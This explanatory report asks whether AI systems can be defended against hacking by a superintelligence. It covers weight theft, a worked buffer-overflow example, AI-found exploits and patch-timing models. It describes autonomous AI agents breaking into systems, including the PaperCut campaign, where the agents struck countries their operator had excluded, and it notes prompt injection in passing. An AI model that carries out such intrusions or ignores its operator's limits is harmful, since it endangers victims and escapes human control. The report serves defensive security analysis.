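# Can AI systems be defended against hacking by a superintelligence, and is an air gap the only safe answer?

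## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, and like other software it can have flaws that let outsiders take control of it. Computer security is the study of how attackers use such flaws and how owners can stop them. For most of the field's history, the attackers were people using programs. AI systems now break into computers on their own, which raises the question of what would happen if the attacker were a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including hacking.

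The target considered here is a well-intentioned system: an AI that does what its makers and users legitimately want. Good intentions give it no protection. A thief who copies such an AI can retrain the copy for other purposes, and an intruder who changes its instructions can turn it against the people who rely on it. One answer is that only an air gap would keep it safe. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and less trusted ones, and security engineers have long used it for their most sensitive machines. (Air gaps also come up in proposals for confining an AI that its own makers distrust. That is a separate problem.)

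### What there is to attack

The most valuable part of an AI system is usually its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, explained their value by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who takes the weights pays only the running cost. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing the theft as they are copied out. The model's architecture, the plan of the network before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

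A program loads the model's weights, passes users' requests to the model and returns the answers. Much of its code comes from outside suppliers. The program runs on an operating system and chips. A flaw in either is especially serious, because an attacker who controls the operating system can read the memory that holds the weights, however carefully the program was written.

The network links these machines to one another and, for a commercial product, to the public. Customers expect to reach the model at any hour, which RAND treated as a limit on how far a company can isolate it. An attacker can also hide instructions for the AI in material it reads, such as web pages, emails and uploaded files (prompt injection), or bribe, blackmail or fool people with access. Security engineers call all the points at which an outsider can send something to a system its attack surface.

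RAND listed 38 ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories that run from out-of-date software and stolen passwords to wiretaps, bribery and armed break-in. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and searched for real cases. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to work soon, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. RAND also assumed that states have other methods unknown to outsiders. A strong defense against one category does little against the others; perfect software, for example, would not stop an attacker from bribing an administrator.

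Besides the weights, the know-how behind AI models is worth stealing. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied RAND's method to this know-how and identified 44 ways to attack it. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal an important technique.

Both studies concern theft. An attacker may instead want to alter a system or shut it down. If the AI is well-intentioned, alteration may be the worst of these outcomes, because its users would go on trusting it.

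### A break-in, step by step

Suppose that a company offers an AI assistant, and that customers can upload documents for it to summarise. A small program on the company's web server receives each document. The first bytes of the file give the length of its title, and the program copies that many bytes into a space in memory with room for 64:

```
n = read_number(file)     # length of the title, as given in the file
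copy(file, title, n)      # "title" has room for 64 bytes
```

The programmer forgot to check that `n` is at most 64. That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. Few documents have titles longer than this limit, so the program usually works and the flaw can go unnoticed for years.

Now an attacker uploads a file with a title of 200 bytes. The first 64 fill the space, and the other 136 overwrite whatever lies next to it in memory. That can include the return address, the number from which the processor learns where to continue once the copying is over. Random bytes in that place merely crash the program. Carefully chosen ones send the processor to instructions of the attacker's choice, for instance instructions that open a remote command line. A file that does this reliably is an exploit: a working method or program that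 uses a vulnerability. (Modern operating systems make this step harder. They shuffle the layout of memory and refuse to run data as code, so a real attacker often needs a second flaw that reveals the layout.)

The attacker now controls the web server, which holds no weights but does hold a password for the backup server, stored there for convenience. The backup server holds an administrator's key to the machines that run the model. Spreading from the first machine to others on the same network is called lateral movement. In this example, the attacker needs no further software flaw, only the carelessly stored password and key.

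The flaw is a zero-day while the maker of the upload program does not know of it or has not finished a fix, because the maker has had zero days to deal with it. Eventually the maker finds out, adds the line `if n > 64: reject(file)` and publishes the corrected version, called the patch. The flaw is then an n-day, which means that a fix exists but some machines still lack it. Attackers can also learn of the flaw from the patch, by comparing the old version with the new one to see what was missing. If the company installs the patch thirty days after it is published, its patch window is thirty days. RAND listed attacks on unpatched software separately from attacks with zero-days, and also distinguished attackers who have zero-days available at scale and do not need to hunt for each one.

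Many vulnerabilities have nothing to do with memory. The essay *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, by the creator of a widely used library for blockchain programs, defines a vulnerability as a mismatch between what the programmer intended and what the program does. One example is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The developers intended each investor to withdraw their own share. They did not foresee that a single transaction could trigger the withdrawal many times, and in 2016 an attacker used this to take about $50 million.

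AI systems have everyday flaws of this kind. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the security firm Codewall aimed an autonomous AI agent at Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's AI assistant, which more than 43,000 employees use. The agent had no password and no human help. Lilli's code handled the values in incoming requests safely but pasted the names of the data fields straight into database commands, so a specially written name could become part of a command. Ordinary scanning tools had missed this flaw. The agent worked it out over 15 blind attempts, and within two hours it could read and change everything in the live database. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* dates the attack to February 28, 2026. Programmers have known about this type of flaw for decades, and it was in the software around the model.

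### The argument for isolation

The case for the air gap as the only safe answer has four premises:

1. Every useful connected system has exploitable flaws.
2. AI finds and uses such flaws faster than people repair them.
3. Even a defender with AI help cannot close the gap against a stronger attacker.
4. An attacker cannot exploit what it cannot reach.

Hence only isolation protects.

The following sections test these premises. Premises 2 and 3 matter for a useful system only if premise 1 holds for it, because speed and skill can't help an attacker find a flaw that doesn't exist. If premise 1 does hold, the outcome depends on the other two, since a flaw does no harm if the defender repairs it before anyone uses it.

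Premise 4 looks true by definition, so it supports the conclusion less than it appears to. The conclusion also needs the factual claim that disconnecting a machine from the network puts it out of reach. RAND's list of attacks includes digital access to air-gapped networks, and an attacker can bribe people without a network connection to the machine. Reach is also a matter of degree, but the argument treats all connected machines alike. A machine that accepts only one kind of short message, in one fixed format, has a tiny attack surface compared with one that opens any document a stranger sends.

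### Today's software and any possible software

People who say that a superintelligence could hack anything may mean that it could break today's software (the weak claim) or that it could break any software anyone could build (the strong claim).

There is little reason to doubt the weak claim. An agent well short of superintelligence hacked Lilli, and RAND noted severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. But no amount of such evidence can establish the strong claim, because it comes from software that people wrote in large quantities under commercial pressure, mostly without proving it correct.

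*Thoughts on Superintelligence Security* stresses how hard it is, even for careful developers, to write software that behaves as intended. *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk*, an essay by a computer scientist, argues that a system without vulnerabilities is possible, because vulnerabilities are mistakes and broken assumptions, and "someone has to put them there". Both can be right, since building such a system can be very hard and still possible. The essay also identifies a limit on clever attackers. A program responds to each input in a definite way, so greater intelligence can help an attacker choose an input, but it cannot produce a forbidden result if no input leads to one.

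Taken literally, the strong claim is false, because a program that reads one character and switches a lamp on or off can be free of flaws. Premise 1 is the version worth arguing about. It concerns systems as useful as an AI model, with all the code, chips and people that such a model needs, and the argument for isolation fails without it. A further, practical question is whether people will build flawless software for such systems in time, assuming they can.

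### One system or the whole world

An early exchange on the discussion site LessWrong was about that practical question. It took place between two readers in the comments on a 2012 interview with Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science. Demski did not take part in the exchange. The interview was one of a series on AI risk that Alexander Kruel published between 2011 and 2013, which Gyrodiot (2020) lists in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*.

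One reader thought that an AI could easily seize a few hundred computers and keep itself running on them. A second reader rejected the view of security as an arms race that the smarter side always wins, because a program that is correct in certain stated respects stays correct whoever attacks it. Researchers already had prototypes of operating systems with mathematical proofs of such correctness. The second reader was willing to bet that within ten years most systems would be closed to remote attack unless a user helped the attacker, and that people with proof systems and better programming tools would be able to build secure networked systems before AI became dangerous. The first reader granted that security was possible in principle but doubted that it would soon become reliable in practice. This reader added that, in any case, the AI would need to infect only a few hundred or a few thousand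 machines worldwide, which careless users alone might make possible, and that it could also earn money and buy computing power.

The ten years ended in 2022. In 2026, Codewall's agent broke into Lilli without help from any user. One break-in cannot settle a bet about most systems, but it is some evidence against that bet. The other bet was about what people would be able to build, not what they have installed.

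The two readers were also answering different questions. One had in mind whether a given system could be secure, the other whether all of the world's systems would be. Some arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Take a round figure of one billion connected computers, and suppose that an attacker can get into just one in 200,000. The owner of any particular machine then has a 99.9995% chance of being safe. The attacker still ends up with 5,000 machines, which is enough for the first reader's scenario. (Real machines are not equally exposed, and a determined attacker does not pick targets at random, so the figures illustrate the point and estimate nothing.)

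For a well-intentioned AI with a capable owner, the most important question is whether a single system can be defended. Its owner can choose the software, remove what the system does not need, and spend far more per machine than the world could if it had to protect every machine. But other people's weak security still puts the system at risk. An attacker with thousands of stolen machines and plenty of money can rehearse its exploits, break into the firms that supply the target's code and chips, and bribe the people who hold the target's keys.

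## How AI finds software flaws and turns them into attacks

The second premise in the case for isolation is that AI finds and uses flaws faster than people repair them. Until recently, attackers needed scarce experts to discover a flaw and build a useful exploit for it. AI systems now do both, and the evidence of how well they do so comes from laboratory tests and real break-ins.

### Finding a flaw

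Before AI could help, people looked for flaws in two main ways. An expert could read the code, which takes a long time when a program has millions of lines. Or a tool called a fuzzer could feed the program huge numbers of scrambled inputs and record which ones crashed it. Fuzzers are fast, but they are best at finding flaws that many different inputs trigger. A fuzzer would soon find the title-length flaw in the upload program described earlier, since any overlong title triggers it, but it would be far less likely to find a flaw that appears only when two users change the same file at almost the same moment and in a certain order.

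An AI agent can combine an expert's code reading with a fuzzer's testing. Given the upload program, it would notice that the length `n` comes from the file and that no nearby code limits it, and guess that a long title overwrites memory. The guess might be wrong, because another part of the program may already reject documents with long titles. So the agent makes a document with a 200-byte title, runs the program on it and checks what happens to the memory. If the program rejects the document, the agent drops the guess and moves on.

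Without the test, false alarms pile up, because language models can convincingly describe flaws that do not exist. The makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, published security fixes on October 21, 2026. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reported that hundreds of supposed demonstrations of how to exploit the flaws followed. They did not work and were probably AI-made, but defenders still had to check them.

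Models could find real flaws even before they had tools for testing. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the part of the Linux operating system that shares files over a network. Heelan explained in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that the model only read the code and could not run anything. This was one flaw, in a component that an expert had already chosen and was studying.

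### Turning a flaw into an attack

To take control of a machine, an attacker has to get past the shuffled memory layout and the ban on running data as code. The attacker can get around the ban by stringing together small fragments of code already in the program to do what they want.

Anthropic described an exploit of this kind that its model Claude Mythos Preview wrote on its own. It attacked the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, a free operating system, using a chain of 20 fragments split across several network messages, and gave full control of the machine to someone who had not logged in. The model also built exploits for Linux that defeated the shuffled layout and relied on split-second timing.

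A single flaw often gives attackers only part of what they want, so they use several in a row. A flaw in a web program might let a stranger run commands from an account with few rights. A flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, might then give the attacker control of root, the administrator account that can read and change everything. If the machine is virtual, meaning a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others, the attacker needs another flaw to reach the real computer underneath. In controlled tests, agents running on OpenAI's models combined flaws to break out of a virtual machine, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

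Exploit writing suits AI agents because success is easy to check. An agent can test whether it has gained root access and, if it hasn't, change something and try again on a fresh copy of the target, while many other agents do the same in parallel. Using agents also removes the need for an expert. Anthropic's engineers, some with no formal security training, asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way into a program and had a complete, working exploit by the next morning.

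### Why a fix helps the attacker

For the upload program, a tool that marks the difference between the old code and the patched code would show this:

```
  n = read_number(file)
+ if n > 64: reject(file)
  copy(file, title, n)
```

The added line shows where the flaw was and what kind of file would have triggered it. An attacker with the patch knows there was a flaw and has only a few lines to read, while someone hunting for a zero-day in the same program would have to read all of it without knowing whether there was anything to find. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google's researchers gave much the same reason for attackers' interest in n-days, saying that the AI needs only the two versions of the program and the maker's notes on what changed.

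The patch also lets an agent test its exploit without a human expert, because a correct exploit should work on the old version and fail on the new one. Attackers now use AI to compare versions, which used to be slow, skilled work, particularly when one update contained hundreds of unrelated changes.

Attackers can use n-days with little effort against owners who are slow to install fixes, but they need zero-days against owners who install fixes promptly. Evidence about zero-days is therefore the most relevant for an AI system with a careful and wealthy owner.

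### What the best models could do in late 2026

In the largest published test of this ability, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, against the latest Linux kernel in mid-October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) described the run stage by stage.

The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. One group of agents picked out the parts that matter for security and that a user with few rights can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group read those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each one inside an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724 (74.7%) in 30 hours.

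Agents then tried to turn the most promising flaws into exploits on machines with the usual desktop Linux protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user root access. Many shared an underlying flaw with another exploit, and OpenAI grouped them into 948 distinct vulnerabilities. In a sample of 166 exploits, the researchers found 10 techniques that neither they nor the outside experts they consulted had seen before.

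In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through a different zero-day from the one assigned. OpenAI then added a check to make sure each exploit used the right flaw. The mix-up also suggests that this part of the kernel had many flaws, since agents could miss the intended one and exploit another.

Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were zero-days, meaning they were previously unknown. A single run found them in software that experts have studied for decades.

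The cost matters as much as the count. The whole run used $1,213,430 of computing at OpenAI's list prices for customers, or about $1,280 for each of the 948. Hacking contests have paid between $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this type, as Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* noted. (A prize is not the same as what the work costs an expert, so the comparison is loose.)

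Progress within the year was fast. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO's news report on the research, *OpenAI*. That comes to roughly $3,100 each. By October, OpenAI was spending a little over twice as much and getting more than five times as many exploits, so higher spending explains only part of the increase. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that both models worked within the same testing system, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

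OpenAI, quoted by ENTER.CO, concluded that for the short and medium term, defenders should treat a well-resourced attacker's low-privilege account on an operating system without the latest patches as equivalent to root access. If such an attacker breaks into the program that handles customers' files on an unpatched machine, the operating system therefore no longer does much to protect the model weights.

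All 948 exploits start from inside, however. They need an account on the machine, or some other way to run a program there. Breaking in from outside is a separate task, and the results for it are more mixed:

| Test of GPT-6 Cyber | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RemoteExploitBench | Attack business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL over a network | 95% of tasks |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a flaw that the testers specify, in a remote target | 48.5% (predecessor: 32.1%) |
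| Web penetration test | Find the flaws in web applications without seeing their source code | 40.3% of the flaws (GPT-6 Astra: 32%) |

ETV Bharat reported that the model failed only one task in RemoteExploitBench, which implies that the benchmark has only about 20 tasks. The web test most resembles an attack on a company's private software, and the model missed about three in five flaws in that test. Hiding the code still seems to help defenders somewhat, but it helps less if an AI system is built largely from public components, because an attacker can study those at leisure.

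Companies other than OpenAI have found similar abilities. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for dangerous hacking skills, has a set of trials called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explained that the targets are real products that anyone can buy or download, with no planted flaws and no set path to follow. A model can therefore fail because there is nothing to find. In these trials, the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran the attacker's code on the server. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the flaw was present in several lines of the product, including the newest release. An attacker would have needed only a network connection to the database.

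Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, put GPT-6 Cyber on the network of a mock power plant and gave it almost no information. The model identified which machines controlled the plant and which were office computers. It then found two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in the software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that cut the current when there is a fault.

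### What attackers have done with it

In March 2026, Google's incident-response unit Mandiant still did not regard AI as the direct cause of breaches in the previous year. By May, Google had seen an attacker use AI to help find a flaw and write the exploit. In July, the security company Palo Alto Networks described a campaign in which one person sent an AI agent a single instruction by chat message and left. The agent, which ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then chose new targets itself. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that investigators learned so much about the campaign because the agent had accidentally exposed its own working folder to the internet.

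The best-documented case is an attack on PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing. GreyNoise, a company that watches attack traffic through a network of decoy machines, reconstructed it almost minute by minute. PaperCut published a warning about two flaws on August 27, 2026. Four days later, at 14:44 Greenwich time, an attacker who probably spoke Russian opened an empty workspace and downloaded the warning and the versions of PaperCut from before and after the fix. By 15:54 the attacker's AI agents were comparing the two versions and developing exploits, which they tried on both patched and unpatched servers. Meanwhile, they compiled lists of organisations that seemed to run the old version and built a practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server and eight invented users.

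At 18:39, just under four hours after the start, the attacker broke into a real server in Australia. About two hours later, the attacker controlled that victim's whole Windows network. The full campaign began the next morning with hundreds of agents, which broke into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds. In total, the attacker broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Almost half of the servers were in education.

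The attacker's agents used OpenAI's Codex software to run their tools, but the model behind it came from DeepSeek and was not the best available. People still played some part, since the agents stopped at one point to ask for permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate investigation, recovered the project's files and found that, besides writing code, AI kept track of what had worked and what was blocked, and carried this over from one session to the next.

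The case has limits as evidence. The fix, which would have stopped the attack, had been available for four days. A web filter run by Cloudflare stopped the agents at one organisation that appeared to be vulnerable. The attacker took control of the entire network at only 12 of the 395 organisations. Defenders did not necessarily prevent this at the other 383, because GreyNoise did not see the attacker follow up on every break-in. The agents took between 5 and 144 minutes to gain full control, and in some of those networks they used two flaws from 2021 that the owners had never patched.

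The agents were also hard to control. Their operator had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but they still broke into servers in China, Kazakhstan and several others on the list.

In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a further step in automation, a system called exploit_agent that Google's investigators had found on a server its owner had left open to the internet. It ran around the clock using several language models. According to Hindustan Times, it compared popular web programs before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, wrote an attack and launched it at sites still running the old version, without needing human approval for any step.

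The server also held data stolen from victims, but it is less clear whether exploit_agent stole it. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* pointed out that Google did not say how many organisations the system had broken into, or link the stolen data to any exploit the system had written. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, made a stronger claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, calling it the first case Google had identified in which an attacker automated everything from finding the flaw to gaining access to organisations.

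Google's researchers wrote that such systems "trade stealth for velocity", TechRadar reported, though they expect the systems to become stealthier. Being easy to detect matters little to a criminal who wants hundreds of careless victims, but it would be a serious problem for someone trying to copy terabytes of model weights out of a closely watched data centre.

### Why so few flaws are exploited

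Attackers do not appear to be using thousands of AI-made exploits, even though AI can produce them so cheaply. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared the flaws that people disclose with those that attackers use, and Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the figures. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities, against 127 in all of 2025. Only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431, were known to have been used in a real attack.

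VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a share of 1.4%, six times Google's, but the two figures measure different things. Google's covers only flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, counted 495 flaws of any age that attackers were first seen using in the first half of 2026, and divided by the number of flaws published in those six months (about 35,000, to judge from the percentage). Of the 495, 148 had been public for more than a year. If VulnCheck had counted only flaws disclosed in 2026, its share would be between 0.5% and 1%, by a rough calculation from the ages it lists.

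The rest of the gap probably comes from where each company looks and what it accepts as evidence. VulnCheck draws on reports from dozens of organisations and on its own decoy servers, and a third of its entries concern software for managing websites, much of it small add-ons for WordPress. Recorded Future, another security company, leaves out flaws seen only in attacks on decoys but includes old ones, and lists at least 70 that attackers used in August alone. Old flaws make a large difference to any such count, as Cisco Talos (2026) found that 46% of the flaws on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities halfway through 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier.

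None of these percentages is a good measure of danger, because the share of flaws that are exploited can fall while attacks increase. VulnCheck's share has dropped by almost half from 2.7% in late 2023. In the latest half-year, the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10%, but the share fell because the number of published flaws rose 45%. When defenders use AI to find and report thousands of flaws, they lower the share further without making anyone's machine harder to attack.

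The counts also don't reflect the number of victims. The whole PaperCut campaign adds two flaws to the total, though it hit 395 organisations. Flaws are also left out if nobody notices their use, especially zero-days that a state uses quietly against a few targets. Google said its own count of zero-days in 2025 might not include all of them. Flaws in cloud services can also be missing, because cloud companies often repair them without entering them in the public catalogue.

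ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google saw attackers exploit an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026. Most of the increase came from n-days, which rose from between two and three a month to about seven, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11. This pattern would be expected if attackers were using AI mainly to read patches, although Google offered that explanation only as a possibility.

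The smaller rise in zero-days is harder to interpret. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggested to ITPro that either AI was not yet good enough to find important zero-days in large numbers, or attackers were finding them and keeping them secret, which he thought less likely. OpenAI's kernel run, published a few weeks later, is evidence against the first explanation, at least for the best models. But the criminals Google can observe may not have had models that good. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that AI tools have "almost certainly" increased the discovery of zero-days, ENTER.CO reported.

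### From today's models to a superintelligence

Premise 2 compares the speed of attack with the speed of repair. The evidence for fast attacks is strong. For n-days, a criminal using an AI model that wasn't the best available went from a published fix to a break-in within an afternoon. For zero-days, the evidence comes from defenders' laboratories, but the software involved, the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser, is among the most closely examined in the world. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox. An owner can't assume that an attacker would need months of expert work to break into software like this.

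Defenders can use the same ability, so these results don't settle premise 2 by themselves. OpenAI's system wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws. Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, expects that code will be harder to exploit than ever once developers build such models into their everyday work. He sees the danger in the period before that, while attackers can use the models against software that nobody has fixed yet (deSouza 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*).

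A superintelligence should find at least what GPT-6 Cyber found in the kernel, and it would presumably do better at the things today's agents do badly, such as staying hidden and attacking programs whose code they can't see. No one knows how much more it would find. The number of exploits rose from 166 to 948 in three months, but that growth can't simply be projected forward, because the kernel contains a fixed number of flaws at any moment and no one knows how many. Cybernews quotes OpenAI's conditional forecast that, within a few years, frontier models will probably be able to discover the vulnerabilities in a given project "if there are vulnerabilities" in it.

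The kernel also doesn't have to be as exposed as it was in this test. OpenAI's agents worked on the 7% of the code that an ordinary user can reach on a desktop system with standard settings. A machine that only runs an AI model could do without much of that code. If its owner also stops outsiders from running programs on it, an attacker can't use any of the 948 exploits without first finding another way in.

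## Why fixes arrive later than attacks

AI can write patches, as OpenAI's agents did for the Linux kernel, but a patch protects a machine only after someone installs it. Before that, someone has to report the flaw, the software's makers confirm it, and a programmer writes a fix. Colleagues review and test the fix, the makers release it, and the owner of each machine installs it. Attackers have less to do, and they can try again if an exploit fails, while a faulty fix can break the software of everyone who installs it.

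### Two years to fix one flaw

PHP2Shell is the nickname of two flaws in PHP, which about 70% of websites use. One of them was in how PHP handled a request that reached its memory limit. PHP jumped straight to its clean-up code, even if it was halfway through building a piece of data, and the clean-up code treated the half-built data as complete. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), a stranger could use this to run commands on the server by sending a carefully built request.

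A programmer first noticed signs of the PHP vulnerability in 2024, while working through the results of a security audit. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), nobody had yet found a way to attack through it, so the PHP team dealt with clearer dangers first. The team considered several fixes, but these risked breaking existing programs, making servers easier to crash, or forcing outside developers to change their add-ons. The PHP Foundation, which pays programmers to maintain the language, later admitted that the security team had feared publishing the wrong fix. Work stalled and restarted for months, as ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reported.

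On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI independently reported the cause the same day. The PHP team made the fix its top priority and eventually scheduled the release for October 22, which was 72 days after the report.

AI sped up the early steps. Calif's researchers used a model in their search, although a person chose where to look. The PHP team used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to check reports, reproduce attacks and group reports with the same cause. But people made every decision and worked on every patch, and the team had only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware. Since July, they had also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, repeated earlier ones or couldn't be reproduced.

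Many smaller projects depend on volunteers. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) suggests answering a report quickly and perhaps asking for up to two weeks to make a first assessment, whereas the PaperCut attackers needed less than four hours.

### Secrecy before the fix

People who find a software flaw usually keep it secret for 90 days or until a patch is available (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*, 2026). This gives the software's makers time to fix it, but only if attackers can't do much with the hints that get out. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported using AI agents to find an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch was available. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his report and the programmer Simon Willison, who thought such speed was incompatible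 with how open-source projects keep new flaws secret. Madhavapeddy's report is one expert's experience, not a controlled test, and an outsider might need a better hint.

The PHP team's secret leaked in several ways. On October 17, four days before the fix came out, one of Amazon's decoy machines recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reported that Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

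Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. At about 15:00 Greenwich time on October 20, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, without technical details. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day. At about 20:00, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit at work. Fastly, which filters traffic for many websites, saw the first tool named after PHP2Shell at 03:59 the next morning.

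The security company Chainguard had received the patch in advance and released repaired software at 07:41, more than six hours before the agreed time. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reported the PHP Foundation's complaint that attackers could study the fix while other users still waited for it. By the official release at 14:00, more than 100 internet addresses had used tools named after PHP2Shell.

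It isn't clear which leak helped the attackers, or how many of these tools worked. About a third of the traffic that Fastly recorded through midday on October 22 described itself as defensive. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, but attempts are not break-ins. The first confirmed break-ins came from a campaign that began on October 23, two days after the fix. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reported that the attackers targeted firewalls running an outdated operating system, and gained root access through a second flaw that had been public since May. So attackers were trying to use PHP2Shell before its fix was out, but the known victims are ones who had not updated. (Others may still come to light, since victims often discover a break-in weeks or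 months later.)

### Getting the fix onto machines

Updating PHP takes little work on a well-kept server, but many website owners rent space on a shared server and had to wait for the hosting company to do it. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) added that many teams struggled to confirm afterwards that they were safe, because the version numbers their servers displayed were unreliable.

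Old systems are a bigger problem. Tom's Hardware reported that 73% of PHP installations ran versions that no longer received regular support. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026) reported that the PHP team made minimal fixes for some of these versions, but none for 7.3 or earlier. PHP also runs inside network devices and control panels that nobody maintains. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, expects those to be "targets for a long time", according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

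Even when a fix exists, installing it may mean stopping a service that customers or managers want to keep running. AI can prepare an update in minutes, but the people who run a hospital or factory still have to agree to any shutdown it requires. @IT's reporter thought a public warning from Japan's prime minister had helped engineers persuade their managers to accept the interruption.

A simple calculation shows why slow installation matters more as exploits get faster. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that half of the machines still without a fix install it every 7 days. After *t* days, the share still open is (1/2)^(*t*/7):

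| Time from the fix to a working exploit | Machines still open |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 5% |
| 4 days | 67% |
| 4 hours | 98% |

Owners install the fix at the same rate in all three rows. To get the unpatched share back to 5% when an exploit arrives in four hours, half of the remaining machines would have to install the fix every 56 minutes. Real installation is less regular, because machines that update themselves get the fix quickly and some others never get it.

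The table describes a whole population. An owner who installs every fix within an hour escapes the four-hour exploit, but installing quickly doesn't help while the makers are still working on a fix.

### When flaws wait in line

Developers have many flaws to repair, and more attackers can target a flaw while it waits to be fixed. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

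In their model, new flaws appear at random at an average rate γ. The defender discovers them at rate δ, so each flaw goes unnoticed for 1/δ on average. The defender then repairs flaws one at a time, in order of discovery, at rate μ. Since new flaws keep arriving, the average time from discovery to repair depends on the spare capacity, μ − γ. If a team can repair 10 flaws a week and receives 8, that time is half a week. If it receives 9, the time is a week, and if it receives 10 or more, the backlog grows without end.

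Attackers meanwhile find the flaw independently, and each attacker attracts others at rate λ. An attacker uses the flaw at rate θ and then leaves, so the crowd grows at the net rate κ = λ − θ. The researchers proved that the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only under this condition:

```
κ < δ   and   κ < μ − γ
```

The average number of attacks per flaw therefore stays finite only if attackers gather more slowly than the defender discovers flaws, and also more slowly than the defender's spare repair capacity clears them. If either condition fails, most flaws may still attract few attacks, but the rare ones that stay open for a very long time attract enough to make the average infinite. Extra speed in either discovery or repair can't make up for too little in the other. With a fixed budget for both, the defender does best by making the discovery rate equal to the spare repair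 capacity.

Cosandal and colleagues then asked what happens if AI makes both sides twice as fast:

| | Before | Both sides twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth, κ | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate, δ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare repair capacity, μ − γ | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | no limit |

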